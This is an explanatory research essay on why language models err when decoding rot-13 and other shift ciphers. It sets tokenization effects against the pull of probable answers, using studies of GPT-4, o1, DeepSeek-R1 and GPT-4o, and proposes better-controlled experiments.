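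The model treats every text as a substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another according to a secret key. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the real letter behind each symbol from the model's hidden state, then combined its predictions over a stretch of text to reconstruct the key. The reconstruction's average accuracy rose as the model read more text, reaching 99.6%.

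They show that an ideal model of this type would use Bayes' rule. All keys are equally likely at the start, so after the model has read some ciphertext, the probability of a key is

P(key | ciphertext) ∝ P(the text that the key produces).

If one key turns the ciphertext into "the cat sat" and another turns it into "tho cet set", the model should favour the first key because its output has a higher prior probability, and nothing else distinguishes the two keys.

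This shows that a model without a subword vocabulary can rely on the probability of the answer to solve a cipher. The same reasoning would lead to the wrong key for a message that really did say "tho cet set". The model should therefore be less accurate on improbable text, although Huang and colleagues did not test this. Shuffling the words of a sentence might have little effect, since most of the clues to the key are in the words' spelling, but random strings of letters should be much harder.

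The rot-13 prompt states the rule, so a model that applied it perfectly would not need the prior, whereas someone who solves a substitution cipher without the key always does. The lexinvariant model is therefore evidence that reliance on the prior doesn't require a subword tokenizer, but it can't show how much GPT-4 relied on the prior when the prompt gave it the rule.

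## Decoding letter by letter and the results of reasoning models

An ordinary language model can partly imitate a byte-level one by writing out a word letter by letter. Each standalone letter is its own token, so writing the letters out makes the word's spelling visible to the model and reduces the effect of the original split. Researchers get models to do this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Spelling words out only partly controls for tokenization, because the model still reads the ciphertext and writes the final answer in ordinary tokens.

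### One word in three steps

Suppose the tokenizer splits "bjy", the rot-13 form of "owl", into "b" and "jy". To decode it letter by letter, a model has to separate the letters, shift each one and join the results.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error from tokenization | Possible error from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | b, j, y | The model gets the letters inside "jy" wrong | Unlikely, since ciphertext resembles no particular word |
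| Shift | o, w, l | Almost none, since each letter is one token | After "o" and "w", the model expects "n" and writes it |
| Join | owl | A rare answer may need several tokens in an unfamiliar order | The model writes "own" although it has just listed an "l" |

The two explanations are hardest to tell apart in the last step, because a rare answer is improbable and usually takes more tokens, so experiments with this method still have to match the answers' token counts.

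### Two-token answers at every shift

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy combined the two controls. The correct answers were the seven-letter, two-token strings described earlier. They estimated each string's probability with GPT-2, as in the acronym task, then picked five evenly spaced levels of log probability and took 150 strings near each. The most probable group includes "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", while the least probable consists of nonsense such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". They enciphered the strings with all 25 shifts and tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each group.

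They compared four prompts, each with one solved example:

| Prompt | What the example shows | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the ciphertext and the answer | Zero at most shifts |
| Letters | Each letter and its replacement on a numbered line, then the answer | 32% on average |
| Arithmetic | Each letter turned into a number from 0 to 25, shifted, and turned back | Higher than with letters |
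| Numbers only | The same calculation on a sequence of numbers, with no letters at all | Nearly perfect |

GPT-4 could clearly do the arithmetic. But the numbers-only version removes two possible causes of error at once, hidden letters and words to guess, so it can't show which one caused the errors in the other versions.

Prabhakar and colleagues also tested whether writing the decoded letters helped GPT-4 or whether the extra steps alone did. They told it to work through the same steps but to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Its accuracy was then similar to that with the standard prompt, so it needed to write out the letters to benefit from the steps. Many of its wrong answers were words such as "encryption" and "Instagram", which fit a prompt about ciphers.

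To separate the influences on accuracy with the letter prompt, they fitted a logistic regression with five variables:

correct ~ log P(input) + log P(output) + frequency of the shift online + *s* + min(*s*, 26 − *s*)

Here *s* is the size of the shift. The last term is the fewest places a letter has to move in either direction, since a model can undo a shift of 25 by moving one place forward. Output probability, shift frequency and both measures of the number of steps were significant (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, recovered towards 25, and had a separate peak at 13, the most common shift online.

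The regression does not include token counts. Every answer has two tokens, so token count cannot explain the effect of output probability. The ciphertexts split into different numbers of tokens, but Prabhakar and colleagues tested every string at all 25 shifts, which should average out most of that variation. Token familiarity is a bigger problem, because GPT-4 had probably almost never written "rouw" after "xcb", whereas the two tokens of "mariner" are a normal sequence.

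They ran the standard and letter prompts on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B as well, and describe the trends as similar to GPT-4's. They plot these results without stating the accuracies, and they fitted the regression only to GPT-4. (Llama 3.1 wrote out steps even with the standard prompt, though the letter prompt still improved its accuracy.)

Prabhakar and colleagues also counted tokens only with GPT-4's tokenizer, so the token match is established only for that model. Llama 3 has a larger vocabulary, so it might encode a word like "paywall" as one token but a nonsense string still as two or more. The other two models also show an effect of output probability, but their results don't have the same control for tokenization.

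### Where the letter-by-letter errors arise

GPT-4's written steps show where it went wrong. For two of the shifts, Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 listed all seven letters correctly and how often its final answer was right. Each row below covers 100 strings.

| Shift and answers | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong | Accuracy |
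|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, most probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 | 53% |
| 4, least probable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 | 8% |
| 13, most probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 | 70% |
| 13, least probable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 | 26% |

The lists of letters were about equally accurate for common words and nonsense. With a shift of four, GPT-4 listed all the letters correctly for 26 common words and 21 nonsense strings, a difference that could easily be chance. With a shift of thirteen, it did so for 16 of each. Output probability therefore made little difference while GPT-4 was separating and shifting letters. Nearly the whole gap between common words and nonsense arose when it joined the letters.

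Most of the accuracy gap comes from cases where the model listed wrong letters but still gave the right answer. These cases account for 33 of the 45 points with a shift of four, and 36 of the 44 points with a shift of thirteen. A model that lists "s, t, a, z" and then writes "stay" will be right more often if the answers are real words. The prior is a more obvious source of such corrections than tokenization.

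The prior can't be the only source of these corrections, though. In rot-13, GPT-4 also got 19 nonsense strings right despite errors in its list of decoded letters, and nobody could guess "xcbrouw" from a partly wrong list. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also decode rot-13 directly from ciphertext to text, because it had seen so much of that cipher in training. With a shift of four, which is much rarer online, it corrected only one nonsense string.

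The rest of the gap comes from correct lists that GPT-4 failed to join correctly. With a shift of four, this happened to 14 of 21 correct lists for nonsense strings and 7 of 26 for common words. All the letters were visible and every answer had two tokens, so the remaining explanations are the prior and the unfamiliar token combinations. These joining errors account for 12 of the 45 points at a shift of four and 8 of the 44 at thirteen. Unfamiliar tokens may also have prevented some rescues, so their share of the gap could be somewhat larger.

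Tokenization could still have contributed indirectly. The prior can correct an answer only if the letter-by-letter list is wrong, and the lists might have been wrong so often because tokenization hides spelling from the model. But according to Prabhakar and colleagues, models this strong rarely miscopied letters from the ciphertext. With shifts of 20 to 23, at least some of the wrong letters came from moving the right number of places in the wrong direction, which is not a spelling mistake.

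The counts in the table cover only two of the 25 shifts. According to the study, GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than its lists over all shifts, so rescues were probably less common at other shifts.

### Whole sentences

McCoy and colleagues had already tried chain-of-thought prompting on the sentences from their 2023 experiments. They compared several ways of writing the steps. They expected the best to be one that shifts every letter in the sentence back one place in the alphabet at each step, but a version with one letter per numbered line did better. The sentences average about 99 characters, so GPT-4 had to write about that many lines and then join the results into a sentence.

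This substantially improved decoding, but output probability remained significant for GPT-4 (p < 10⁻⁸). As before, the regression controlled for length in characters and tokens. Output probability was also significant when the prompt told GPT-4 only to think step by step (p < 10⁻⁷). McCoy and colleagues graph the accuracies without giving the numbers, and the p-values can't show whether the gap narrowed.

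Writing out the letters appeared to lower accuracy on encoding. The model then has to join the letters into ciphertext, which is improbable and splits into many tokens, so either the low probability or the tokenization could explain the drop.

One of their informal tests shows that a model's answer can differ from the letters it has just decoded. They gave the chat version of GPT-4 a rot-10 message that begins with the word "Those". It decoded the first five letters as A, i, m, w and e, only the last of which is right. It then decoded the whole message as "After you understand the method used for this simple message", which doesn't match either the correct letters or the ones it had listed.

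### OpenAI's o1 and the length of its reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without a special prompt. OpenAI trained o1, released in preview in September 2024, to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Users see only o1's answer and the number of "thinking tokens" it wrote before answering.

McCoy and colleagues reported that o1-preview scored 92% on shift ciphers with the most probable answers and 47% on those with the least probable, far above GPT-4's 51% and 13%. But o1's odds of success were about 13 times as high on the most probable answers as on the least probable, compared with 7 times for GPT-4. By this measure, letter-by-letter reasoning had not made o1 less sensitive to output probability, although the ratio is imprecise because o1 made so few errors on the probable answers. The model was also more accurate on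 probable answers than on improbable ones in Pig Latin, word-order reversal and article swapping.

In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues take this as further evidence that improbable answers are harder for it. However, fragmentation can also raise the number of thinking tokens. A model that drafts its answer three times needs 60 more tokens for a 40-token answer than for a 20-token one, even if the longer answer is no harder.

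The medium- and low-probability sentences mostly avoid this problem. They contain the same words in a different order, so drafts of the two take the same number of tokens, as do letter-by-letter lists. Fragmentation therefore wouldn't explain o1 reasoning longer about the low-probability sentences. The high-probability sentences are also well matched under GPT-4's tokenizer, but o1's may split them differently. Comparing a common shift with a rare one is fairly safe, since the decoded sentence can stay the same while only the ciphertext changes. Comparisons of common and rare words are unsafe without matched token counts, as are comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

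Longer reasoning also doesn't show what the extra tokens were for. A model might need them to decode the text, or it might decode the text at once and then use them to recheck the result because it looks wrong. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

### Ciphers and reversal after o1

The reasoning of some other models is public and contains such doubts. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave several models ciphers made from English words and from nonsense words. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, often questioned its decoded nonsense and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 decoded the one nonsense message they gave it, but only after a long chain of thought in which it wrote that the output "does not make sense in English".

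R1 failed in all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of three. The correct answer is "udnler coptzh". In four of the attempts, R1 swapped two neighbouring letters, as in "udnelr coptzh". Musawi and Lu report that R1 could work out the letters correctly and still get the final answer wrong, so at least some of these errors arose when it joined the letters together. None of its answers is an English word, so the errors look more like mistakes in assembling unfamiliar tokens than like the prior replacing a rare word with a common one. The prior may still have had some influence, since two attempts ended in "copthz", and "th" is a much more common pair than "tz".

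GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote out the letters without being told to when it decoded a message. These were its results in December 2024, with 25 texts of each kind:

| Shift | English words decoded | Nonsense words decoded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the difference mainly to memorized pairs of English words and ciphertexts. They did not match token counts, and nonsense words usually take more tokens, so the table can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the tokenizer.

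Another of their prompts, which is more informative about hidden letters, told GPT-4o to write a table of letter replacements first. The tables were correct, but with a shift of six it got only 10% of English texts right, compared with 40% when it could choose its own method (both figures combine encoding and decoding). The table does the shifting in advance but leaves the letters of the message inside their tokens. Writing out the message's own letters apparently helped more than having their replacements.

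Reasoning models from that period were also unreliable at reversing text. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) showed models three pairs of plain and encoded text, and the models had to infer the rule and decode a new message. The messages averaged 134 characters.

| Model | Rot-13 | Reversed text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 11% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 60% | 15% |
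| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% | 25% |

These scores aren't comparable with the o1-preview results, because the prompt in that study stated the rule. The answers are also realistic messages about subjects like passports and bank accounts, and they aren't divided into probable and improbable sets.

All these models have since been replaced, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of probable and improbable answers on ciphers, reversal or Pig Latin for 2026 models. Related tests suggest that reasoning reduces problems with letters but doesn't eliminate them. In *SyntaxBench*, which includes recent open models such as Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, accuracy at counting the characters in an English word fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens without reasoning. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with many tokens are also longer and rarer, so fragmentation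 may explain only part of each drop.

*One Byte, One Token* gives a more direct comparison. With reasoning turned on, the original subword model scored 59% at reversing Chinese text, while its byte-level conversion scored 93%. So written reasoning did not make up for the subword tokenizer on this task, unless the extra training during conversion caused the improvement.

Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the influence of the prior either. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested how well models understand sentences with many nested clauses, a task in which spelling hardly matters. On the easier questions about the most complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 points for plausible ones, but Gemini and DeepSeek models gained more on the plausible sentences. If decoding works similarly, we can't infer a newer model's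 sensitivity to output probability from the fact that it reasons.

### Decoding with a program

A model with access to code tools can avoid nearly all of these problems. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o for a Python function that solves the cipher and ran the code themselves, the output was always correct, for both English and nonsense. The answers GPT-4o wrote alongside its code were no better than its answers to other prompts.

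A decoding program works on characters and isn't biased toward common words, so it bypasses both the tokenizer and the prior. The model can still make errors when it copies the ciphertext into the program or, in some cases, the result into its answer. McCoy and colleagues suggest running code as one possible way to overcome sensitivity to probability. Because the program does the decoding, a perfect score with code tools doesn't show whether the model itself is still sensitive, so the tools have to be off in a test of the output-probability effect.

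### Accuracy near the ceiling

Even without tools, a model may do too well for accuracy to reveal the effect. Suppose the odds of success are seven times as high for probable sentences as for improbable ones, as they were for GPT-4 on rot-13. If a newer model decodes 99.9% of the probable sentences, it would decode 99.3% of the improbable ones at the same odds ratio. With 100 sentences in each set, it would average less than one error per set, so the test would probably show no gap even though the odds ratio had not changed.

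A harder task can make the difference visible again. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did much better at alphabetical order when every word in the list began with "i". Similarly, o1 was about equally accurate with shifts of twelve and thirteen when the answers were very probable, but less accurate with twelve than with thirteen when the answers were less probable. To test for the output-probability effect, researchers could use longer messages or rarer shifts, as long as the probable and improbable answers have matched token counts.

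The number of thinking tokens can also show a difference in difficulty when accuracy is nearly the same. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more thinking tokens for the second letters. The same measure would work for comparing the medium- and low-probability sentences, even if a model decoded all of them correctly.

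Turning reasoning off or limiting its length would also lower accuracy, but it would change what the test measures. The model would again have to work with letters it has not written down, so tokenization could affect the results more than it does when the model reasons normally.

With an open model, researchers could test the joining step directly. They could supply the correct letters o, w and l, measure the probability the model gives to "owl" and to "own", and then repeat the measurement with o, w and n. If the model gives more probability to the wrong word "owl" in the second case than to the wrong word "own" in the first, the prior is not the main influence. Using pairs in which both words are single tokens would rule out differences in token count. The test would work even if the model always chose the right word.
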